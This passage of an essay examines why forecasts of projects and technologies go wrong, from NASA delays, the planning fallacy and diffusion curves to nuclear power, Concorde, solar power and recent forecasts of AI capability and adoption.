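| Orion crew capsule | April 2023 | May 2024 | April 2026 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Quiet supersonic aircraft | January 2022 | October 2024 | October 2025 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
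| NISAR radar satellite | September 2022 | October 2024 | July 2025 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Solar electric thrusters | December 2024 | October 2028 | January 2029 | 4.1 | 0.3 |

The combined delay of NASA's major projects can fall without any project speeding up. In GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024), it dropped from 20.9 years to 14.5, mainly because NASA's new Moon rocket and its ground systems, each four years late, were finished and left the list. If nothing else changes, the total will fall below five years once Orion, the supersonic aircraft and NISAR also leave.

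Cost overruns are similarly uneven. GAO found in 2025 that 30 of 53 projects had kept their development costs less than 15% above the baseline, while three Artemis projects accounted for almost half of the overruns. In 2012 GAO reported that the James Webb Space Telescope was more than four years behind schedule and that its development cost had grown by 140%. The telescope launched in December 2021. An average delay is therefore a poor guide to the largest and newest projects, including those needed to send people to the Moon.

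### Optimism or deception

Flyvbjerg thinks planners understate costs and schedules partly out of honest optimism and partly to win approval. He calls deliberate understatement *strategic misrepresentation*. The two causes are hard to tell apart in the data because both lead to forecasts of low costs, early dates and many users.

Some insiders have admitted to deception. In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote about a bus terminal that was about $300 million over budget. He said everyone had always known the estimate was too low, and that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". According to Flyvbjerg, the premier of New South Wales deliberately misled Parliament about the cost of the Sydney Opera House to get it approved. Planners also have a motive to exaggerate whenever approval depends on the forecast, as the space shuttle's approval depended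 on its predicted flight rate.

The lack of improvement over 70 years is also a reason to suspect dishonesty, since people ought to learn from honest mistakes, but honest optimism can persist for decades too. The students in Buehler's experiments knew they were usually late and still made the same mistake again, with nothing to gain from it. Kahneman and Tversky noted that planners often underestimate even when they are penalised for it. The experiments do not show how much of the error in a railway budget comes from honest optimism.

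Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two academics in Australia, wrote that there was "no evidence at all" that delusion and deception were the main causes of low estimates in transport projects, as Forster (2018) reported in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*. Their claim goes too far, given Brown's admission, but we cannot tell from a few admissions how common deception is. Flyvbjerg himself lists other problems, such as inexperienced managers and plans that change during a project.

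More recently, Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, studied Swedish transport projects from 2004 to 2022 and concluded that final costs exceed early estimates because politicians effectively commit to projects before anyone has properly assessed them. Early commitment also makes it easier for people who would benefit from a project to understate its cost. Rough early estimates can be honest, but when they aren't, nobody may check them until it is too late to cancel the project.

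Projects can also go over budget when nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose two equally good railways would each cost £100 million, and engineers are equally likely to estimate £80 million or £120 million for each. If the government builds whichever looks cheaper, it will choose one with an £80 million estimate, and so go over budget, three times out of four, although the engineers' estimates are right on average. Flyvbjerg calls a similar process the "survival of the unfittest", in which the projects with the most flattering forecasts win approval. This cannot explain why students finish late, but it probably adds to the overruns wherever projects compete for money.

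Some people have defended low estimates. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to overcome them, so their ignorance gets useful things built. Bridenstine made a similar case for an early Moon date, arguing that a programme had to get moving to survive. Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman studied only 11 projects and admitted to emphasising unexpected successes. In Flyvbjerg's much larger sample, planners usually underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits.

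All of these explanations suggest that an announced date is too early, so which one is right may not matter much to someone deciding whether to believe the date. It matters more to people trying to improve the forecasts, because training might help planners who are honestly optimistic, but those who understate costs on purpose already know their estimates are too low.

### Correcting a schedule

*Reference class forecasting* uses the outside view to correct a plan. Kahneman and Tversky set out a five-step version in 1977, and Flyvbjerg later developed an eight-step procedure for large projects, according to a case study for REF, Britain's assessment of university research.

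Suppose a government plans to build a dam in ten years. The analyst first chooses a reference class, here past dams. Percentage delays are easier to compare than delays in years because dams differ in size. The analyst then finds the average delay, which is 45% on Flyvbjerg's figures and implies 14.5 years for this dam. Engineers who know the site then give their own estimate. Suppose they think this dam is easier than most and will take 11 years.

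The analyst must also judge how well engineers can tell which dams will run late. Suppose that, given any two dams, they correctly pick the one with the longer delay 70% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn this into a score of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The last step moves the engineers' estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = 14.5 + 0.4 × (11 − 14.5) = 13.1 years

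The estimate would be the class average of 14.5 years if the engineers could only guess, and 11 years if they were always right. Both are longer than the official ten years.

A sponsor who wants to be fairly sure of meeting the date needs the whole range of past delays, not just the average. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes institutions adding enough to an estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to a chosen level. Fusion planners have no finished plants to study, so they use records from fission plants, large scientific facilities and space missions.

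The choice of class can change the answer. A class of all dams is large but mixed, while dams by the same builder are more alike but may be too few to show how badly a project can go. Using percentages also assumes that delays grow in proportion to the planned time. If they don't, the predicted delays can be wrong, according to *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023). The estimates for SpaceX had the same uncertainty, because its record fits both a constant ratio and a fixed delay.

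Reference class forecasting can stop forecasts from being too early on average without making the forecast for any particular project more accurate, the same weakness that Buehler and colleagues found in their experiment.

### Plans that never became projects

The planning fallacy fits the two-year delay of the shuttle's first flight well, since it added less than a third to the planned time, but it does not fit the delay in sending a crew to Mars. In August 1969 von Braun's plan allowed 13 years to get a crew there. Adding the dams' average delay of 45% would move the arrival from 1982 to 1988. By the end of 2026 more than 57 years will have passed since then, over four times the planned period. Even the Sydney Opera House, a famous planning disaster, took less than three times as long as planned, about 16 years instead of six.

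The opera house's overrun can be measured because the project was funded until it opened, but nobody funded von Braun's ships, so they have no completion date to compare with the plan. Flyvbjerg measures delays on dams from the decision to build until they start operating, so his average leaves out proposals that were never approved. GAO's schedule data begin only once NASA has a preliminary design and has committed to a date. Of the 52 major projects that GAO had followed to completion or cancellation since 2009, NASA cancelled only three. That count would not include a proposal like the Moon base planned for 1976, which never got as far as a committed date.

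Demand figures have the same gap. A railway with half its expected passengers usually keeps running, so its shortfall appears in the records, but a manufacturer that finds too few buyers stops production or never starts, as Taylor's backers did with the Aerocar. In the early 1980s Americans owned less than a quarter as many personal planes as the lowest official forecast from 1945 had predicted, a worse shortfall than the average Flyvbjerg found for rail projects.

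Kahneman and Tversky recognised that some forecasts, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, have little or no relevant record behind them. For projects such as Moon bases, a different kind of record is missing. To find out how often people build such things at all, researchers would have to list proposals made before anyone had agreed to pay for them and follow every one, including those that were never built.

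## How fast technologies spread

Unfunded proposals leave little record, but once a technology is on sale, researchers can count its users. Economists call its spread *diffusion*. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches measured the share of corn land that American farmers had planted with hybrid seed. The share rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, but states differed in when the rise began, how steep it was and where it stopped. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield applied a similar method to twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways.

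### The diffusion curve

The usual formula for this S shape is the logistic curve:

adoption in year t = S / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here S is the level at which adoption stops rising, t₀ is the year in which it reaches half that level, and k is the growth rate. To see how long the spread takes, compare the people who already use the technology with those who eventually will but don't yet. When adoption is at 10% of its final level, the ratio of the two groups is 1 to 9. At 90% it is 9 to 1. On a logistic curve this ratio grows by a factor of e^k every year, and between those two points it has to grow 81-fold, so

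time from 10% to 90% = ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k

If k is 0.2 a year, the technology takes about 12 years to go from 1% to 10%, because the ratio of users to non-users must grow 11-fold and ln(11) / 0.2 is about 12. During those years the number of users grows by about 22% a year. Going from 10% to 90% takes another 22 years.

A forecaster who sees only the early years can estimate the growth rate k but not the final level S. When adoption is far below its final level, it grows at a nearly steady percentage rate, whether it will stop at 2% of households or 90%. For example, nobody could have told from the 1946 boom in personal aircraft how few Americans would ever own one.

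*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, World Intellectual Property Organization, 2026) reviews economists' explanations for the S shape. People may adopt a technology after learning about it from existing users. The number of new users each year then depends on how often users and non-users meet, which produces a logistic curve. Alternatively, everyone may know about the technology but differ in how much they would gain from it, so each person buys once the price has fallen far enough. The difference matters for forecasting because a technology that spreads by word of mouth can keep spreading at a constant price, while one that spreads because it is getting cheaper will stop spreading when its price stops falling.

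### What sets the speed

Cost and benefit both affect how fast a technology spreads. A farmer could try hybrid seed on one field for the price of a bag, while most of the innovations Mansfield studied required a company to buy new equipment. The benefit is the gain over what the buyer already uses, so a better technology can still spread slowly if the old one works well enough.

How fast a technology spreads also depends on infrastructure. As Fink and colleagues note, cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops as well as factories. New users may have to learn skills, and businesses may have to reorganise before a machine saves them any money. Rules and technical standards can slow or speed adoption. 4G, the fourth generation of mobile networks, had almost every advantage, because phone companies could put much of the equipment on masts they already owned and their customers already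 knew how to use a phone.

How quickly a country adopts a technology seems to depend more on the technology than on the country. Fink and colleagues compared how long different countries took to adopt different technologies. The technology alone accounted for 58% of the variation in adoption time, and the country alone for 28%. Because these shares overlap, the two together accounted for 72%.

### How long countries take to adopt

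The best-known estimates come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted the technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones faster than older ones. Their 2008 draft gave an average of 47 years. Fink and colleagues applied the later version of their method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

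These lags are estimates, because few countries recorded when somebody first used a telephone or a tractor. The method infers the date from the shape of each country's curve:

log of use = starting level + steady trend + b × ln(years since invention − lag)

The logarithm climbs steeply when a technology has just arrived and flattens over time, so how sharply a country's curve bends indicates roughly how long ago the technology arrived. Fink and colleagues kept only the 57% of estimates that were plausible and precise enough, though they still allowed estimated adoption dates up to ten years before a technology's invention.

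| Technology | Start of the clock | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Powered spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954, laboratory cell | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973, prototype | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G networks | 2009, commercial launch | 2 |

Across all 31 technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented, or about two-thirds over a century. Recent technologies spread faster on this measure, but some of the speedup comes from how the researchers measured it.

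Measurements of how long a technology takes to spread start at different stages of its development. Solar power is counted from a demonstration, the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, decades before ordinary customers could buy panels. 4G is counted from when a Norwegian company began selling the service, which leaves out years of laboratory work. The electric car is counted from a General Motors prototype in 1973, though Americans were driving electric cars around 1900. Starting from the earlier date would make the average lag more than a century.

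Fink and colleagues also used an easier measure for mobile networks, counting the people who lived within reach of a signal rather than those who used it. Their 4G data end in 2023, 14 years after the launch, so no country could show a lag longer than that. The average therefore leaves out countries that adopt later, just as averages for forecasts leave out those still unresolved.

Leaving out the mobile networks gives a fairer test, and most of the long-run trend remains. Among technologies invented before 1990, the lag is 0.9% shorter for each later year of invention, or about 60% shorter over a century. The much faster decline that Fink and colleagues report since 1990, 5.7% a year, is based on only three technologies, the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks. The year of invention is also a poor predictor of the lag for any single technology. Kidney transplants and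 solar cells both date from 1954, but solar power took four times as long to spread.

A more serious problem for forecasters is that the researchers chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. The 41-year average therefore covers only successes, and is no guide to how long a new technology will take when it may never spread.

A technology can arrive in a country without becoming common there. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used a technology, on average, about half as intensively as advanced ones. The logistic curve misses this difference because it counts users, not how much each one uses. Comin,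 Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when measured by amount of use.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear power at first seemed to be in the rapid-growth phase of adoption. The first full-scale plant reached full power in December 1957, and between 1965 and 1973 utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, kept raising its forecasts. Resources for the Future, a research institute, noted at the time that the top of each forecast range tended to become the bottom of the next.

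| Forecast | Year forecast | Capacity forecast, gigawatts | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1962 | 1970 | 5 | 7 |
| AEC, 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 |
| AEC, 1967 | 1980 | 120–170 | 52 |
| AEC, 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 | 98 |
| Government expectations before 1979 | 2000 | 340 | 98 |

Gielecki and Hewlett cite the 1972 forecast in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the government's energy statistics agency. The forecast was between 8 and 15 times too high, and higher than even the boom in orders could justify. If utilities had kept ordering 23 reactors a year until 1992 and finished every one, at a gigawatt each, they would have had about 640 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000.

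Part of the error came from overestimating demand. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, reviewed American energy forecasts for 2000 and found that nearly all were too high. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo predicted that energy use would grow by 3.6% a year to 201 exajoules, but actual use was 103. The engineer Chauncey Starr extrapolated the share of energy used to make electricity to 50% in 2000, but the actual share was 33%. Together, these two errors would overstate the energy going into power stations about threefold. The remaining factor of roughly three to five must come mostly from overestimating nuclear power's share of electricity.

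Forecasters expected reactors to get cheaper, but they did not. Westinghouse and General Electric had sold some early plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs, so buyers saw prices below the cost of construction. Gielecki and Hewlett list other reasons utilities lost interest, including rising operating costs, the unsolved problem of nuclear waste and regulators who no longer reliably let utilities recover construction costs from customers. Few people were willing to have a new plant near them.

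The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 cannot have stopped reactor orders, because utilities placed the last one in 1978 and never finished any reactor they ordered after 1973. The accident led to stricter rules, which kept several existing plants shut for long periods. Slower growth in electricity demand fits the timing better, since it reduced the need for new power stations of any kind.

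In 1979 GAO calculated that nuclear capacity would peak at 152 gigawatts if the government immediately stopped issuing construction permits and utilities completed only the plants that already had one. The government imposed no such ban, but capacity still levelled off at about 100 gigawatts because utilities abandoned plants they already had permission to build.

Unlike the flying car, nuclear power came into wide use, and reactors produced 21% of American electricity in 1993. But a forecaster in 1972 who got the growth rate (k) roughly right but the saturation level (S) badly wrong would have made the same mistake as the Atomic Energy Commission.

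### Supersonic airliners

Airliners had become faster for decades, and in the 1960s the industry expected that to continue. Forecasts presented to an airline conference in 1967 put the market at 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978, according to FlightGlobal. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250 Concordes. Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015) reports that in 1967 British and French industry officials expected sales of 350 by 1980.

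The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, of which 14 went into airline service. Airlines had taken out options on 74, and on 122 of a larger, faster rival from Boeing, according to *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, Sakade's history of the project. An option reserves a place in the queue without committing the airline to buy. By December 1972, a British minister told Parliament, Concorde had nine firm orders and 48 remaining options (Hansard 1972). By June 1976 the number sold was still nine, five to British Airways and four to Air France (Hansard 1976). Both airlines belonged to the governments that had paid for the aircraft.

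Concorde burned a lot of fuel and entered service just after the price of oil had soared. It also had to compete with new wide-bodied jets, which carried far more passengers, so airlines could charge lower fares. In September 1970 the secretary of the British Cabinet advised that all further spending would probably be lost. Britain continued anyway, partly because its 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause and cancelling might have meant paying damages of up to £230 million. The market alone might therefore have supported fewer than fourteen Concordes.

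In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States except with special permission, ruling out many possible routes. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a *sonic boom*, like a crack of thunder. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wanted to protect people from booms, but it prohibited the speed itself because researchers could not then say how loud a boom was acceptable.

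The ban on supersonic flight over land explains some of Concorde's lost sales. In 1967 the officials who forecast 350 sales warned that such a ban could cut the number by as much as 40%. By that estimate, it accounts for at most 140 of the 336 forecast sales that never happened. The officials may have underestimated its effect, since a shorter production run raises the price of every aircraft. But Concorde could legally fly at full speed over the Atlantic for 27 years, between some of the world's richest cities, and no airline outside Britain and France ever bought one.

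Environmental objections also helped to end Boeing's project. Congress voted against further funding in March 1971, two years before the ban.

The American ban may soon end. An executive order of June 2025 directed the FAA to repeal it, and the agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). The public had until 17 August to comment, according to DLA Piper (2026), and the old rule stays in force until the FAA issues a final one. Under the proposal, an aircraft could fly at any speed if its boom raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. The operator would have to show, by measurement or modelling, that the aircraft could stay within this limit.

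Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, nearly 20 times that limit, so the new rule would not have helped it. A high-flying aircraft can meet the limit by flying only slightly faster than sound, because the warmer air below bends the shock waves back up before they reach the ground. At that speed, passengers save much less time than they did on Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound.

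### Solar power

Solar power, by contrast, spread faster than forecast. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, 14 years early. By the end of 2024 it had more than 2,000 gigawatts.

The IEA repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, its annual long-range projections showed solar installations per year staying close to their level at the time for decades. Installations instead rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 75 in 2016 and more than 400 in 2023. The 2009 projection implied that total capacity would grow by about 12% a year, but it grew by about 35% a year until 2024.

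People used the IEA's main scenarios as forecasts, although strictly they showed what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced. Governments later adopted stronger policies, but these alone cannot explain an error that the agency repeated for so many years.

The projections missed a feedback loop in which cheaper solar panels attract more buyers, and the extra production lowers the price again. Since the 1970s the price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time total production has doubled. Capacity doubled more than six times between 2009 and 2024, which at that rate would cut the price by about three-quarters, and the actual drop was larger. Albright explained the success of computer forecasts in much the same way. Factories make solar panels by the million, and a household can buy a few, whereas each reactor is a large construction project that takes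 years.

Forecasters in 2009 could see that solar prices had been falling for over thirty years. They had better reason to expect continued growth in solar power than forecasters in 1972 had for nuclear power, because the 1972 forecasts relied on a fall in costs that had not yet happened. Growth in solar power was still not guaranteed, since prices could have stopped falling.

### Amara's law

People who discuss late technologies often quote *Amara's law*, which says that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. Nobody is sure when he said it. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978, while Farnam Street's *Gates’ Law* says he told colleagues in the 1960s. The latter adds that people also credit a version to Bill Gates. The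 science writer Matt Ridley, in a newspaper column on the law, found that colleagues could say only that it came "from some time in the 1960s or 1970s".

The idea may not have started with Amara. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people tend to overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so he was presumably repeating it.

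Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), an economics column, gives two reasons why people overestimate a technology's early effects and underestimate its later ones. Excited people forget the mundane obstacles that delay the effects, and they also fail to see how the effects compound. The diffusion curve can produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose forecasters expect a technology to spread evenly and reach half its eventual users in 25 years, and it does reach half in year 25, but along a logistic curve with a growth rate (k) of 0.2 per year. In year 10 the forecast is 20% and the true figure is 5%, so the forecasters look far too optimistic. By year 35 they look too cautious, because the forecast is 70% and the true figure is 88%.

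Solar power fits the law best, though not perfectly. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter set a goal of getting 20% of American energy from solar and other renewable sources by 2000. The share in 2000 was about 6%, mostly from dams and wood. Long-range expectations then turned out far too low. But the IEA's projections from the 2000s onward were too low even a few years ahead, when the law predicts they would be too high.

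The history of nuclear power contradicts the law. The AEC's 1962 forecasts were slightly too low at 8 and 18 years ahead, and its 1972 forecast was many times too high at 28 years ahead. Supersonic airliners and family aircraft fit only the first half of the law, because forecasters overestimated both in the short run and neither has exceeded their expectations in the long run.

Amara's law works for technologies that eventually spread widely, and those are the ones people remember when they quote it. A forecaster does not yet know whether a disappointing new technology will spread widely, as solar power did, or fail to, as Concorde did. The law also doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, so supporters of supersonic travel can still say, half a century after Concorde's first commercial flight, that the long run has not arrived.

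## Forecasts about artificial intelligence

Forecasters expected too much of nuclear power and too little of solar power. They have made both mistakes about artificial intelligence (AI), in one case about nearly the same achievement. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026, 59 years after Simon's deadline (a signed error of +59) and about 28 years before the researchers' median date (−28). Simon's error would fall to +29 if we count the Robbins conjecture, an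 algebra question from the 1930s that a program settled in 1996.

### A chess champion by 1967

In the same talk, which he published with his colleague Allen Newell in 1958, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about forty years after the prediction.

Simon had some reason for confidence, because he and Newell had already written a program that proved theorems from a logic textbook. But success on small problems did not show how much computing the full problem would take. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead by one more move for each side multiplies the positions to examine by about 1,200. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, far beyond any computer of 1967. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the AI researcher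 John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won.

Early forecasts about machine translation were also too optimistic. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, and the leader of the Georgetown team said machine translation might be practical in important fields within three to five years. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and government funding shrank. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a forecast that is now at least 42 years late.

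Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts' and to earlier predictions that had already failed. The predictions came from different people, so they don't show that anyone kept postponing a date. Selection bias may contribute to the clustering, since someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to announce it.

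### Surveys and tournaments

Surveys reduce that bias by contacting everyone who published at certain conferences. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines one such series, in which AI researchers predicted in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when machines would reach various milestones. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

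| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines could take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the next year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six conferences instead of two, so part of the shift may come from a change in who answered.

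I would not treat any of these dates as precise. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the questions about tasks and occupations mean nearly the same thing, yet the 2023 answers are 69 years apart. Adamczewski also explains that the researchers gave pairs of years and probabilities, from which analysts fitted a curve for each person and then combined the curves. Both steps involve judgement. Forecasts about individual tasks are easier to check. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a high-school essay as well as people do by 2026, and ChatGPT could write a passable one by the end of 2022.

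In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant subject and others *superforecasters*, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities the participants had assigned to four AI results that then happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
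|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving a result a low probability isn't always a mistake, because a test has many possible scores and each may be unlikely beforehand. But the Olympiad forecast had only two outcomes, and an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries. All four results also depended on the same general improvement in AI, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

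The same people were too optimistic about physical technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000. The actual amount was about 10,000. Information technologies also did better than physical ones in the older collections, but different people had often made the two kinds of forecast. Here the same people judged both at the same time, so a difference between forecasters cannot explain the gap.

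On the 38 settled questions, individual participants did no better than an algorithm that continued the current trend. Participants with more accurate short-run forecasts also did not lean toward any particular view of long-term risks.

### Forecasts since 2025

Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. In October 2026 he checked his own forecasts and other people's. In August 2025 he had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

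The Institute's current panel had a similar experience. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long they take human experts. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

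Company leaders were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. He says it would have worked well to expect what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. That is one to three times as long as promised, compared with a median of about three times for SpaceX's new hardware.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher count. By September it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. Five predictions are too few to establish a rate, and the site deliberately looks for the most publicized ones. Todd relied more on panels and measurable benchmarks, so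 the two counts are compatible. Famous people in the industry tended to predict dates that were too early, while panels of outsiders tended to predict dates that were too late.

### The open problems of mathematics

Forecasts underestimated AI most in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027, and even that was more optimistic than the survey of researchers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

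djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four.

A forecast based on the historical rate would have been far too low. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remain unproved a century after they are proposed. At that rate, about 0.7 of any 100 open problems would be solved each year, or about a third of a problem in six months. The actual pace was about 90 times faster. The rate had worked well until then, since it implies about 23 resolutions between 1992 and 2025 and the actual number was below 32, though the two lists of problems differ.

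AI still fails at most of the open problems people give it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's October release contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. Of the 372, 63% were full solutions and another 27% proved special cases. They estimate the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. Only 21% were counterexamples, which can be easier to find by trial and error. djbinder found a similar share among AI's solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems. The share for human mathematicians over the past decade was about a quarter.

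Useful products may take much longer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results and does not expect anyone to deploy its faster Fourier transform soon. He expects some of the ideas to be useful eventually, once people or AI systems have understood and applied them.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars resemble flying cars more than any other branch of AI does, because they are heavy machines that can kill people and need permission to operate. The first convincing demonstration came in 2005, when a Stanford car finished a 132-mile desert race with nobody on board. Companies then promised public services, as air taxi makers did later.

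| Forecast | Predicted year | What happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo, formerly Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 | +3 |
| Ford, 2016: mass-produced driverless cars for taxi services | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | at least +6 |
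| General Motors, 2017: a driverless taxi service in big cities | 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco in 2022; General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 | +3 |
| Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | First paid rides in 2025, in a small fleet with an employee in each car | +5 for the first rides |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with a free choice of stops in a big American city before this year | 2032 | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024 | −8 |

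The companies' forecasts were too early, but Brooks's was too late. He could object that Waymo's cars sometimes stop a short walk from the address, so passengers can't always choose exactly where they stop. AI researchers, who had no launch to announce, made better forecasts. In the 2016 survey they expected AI to drive a truck as well as people do by 2027. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks, although it soon put an observer back in the cab.

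Adoption of driverless cars has barely started. In February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Americans make over a billion trips a day, so this is about one trip in 20,000. Some of the delay is political. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites resistance to driverless cars even though they are safer than human drivers. Waymo also has to buy vehicles and prepare for each new city, while a software company can give a new model to all its customers on the same day.

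### Use in business

Even software spreads much more slowly than its abilities grow. A quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to a Census Bureau survey reported by *Fortune* in December 2026. The bureau's overall figure was 3.7% in September 2023, but part of the rise comes from a broader survey question. McKinsey, a consultancy, found in its 2026 survey that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

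Forecasts of AI adoption have been more accurate than forecasts of capability. The Institute's panel expected AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Todd estimates that the share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected. The share would have to grow by about 26% a year to reach 18% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

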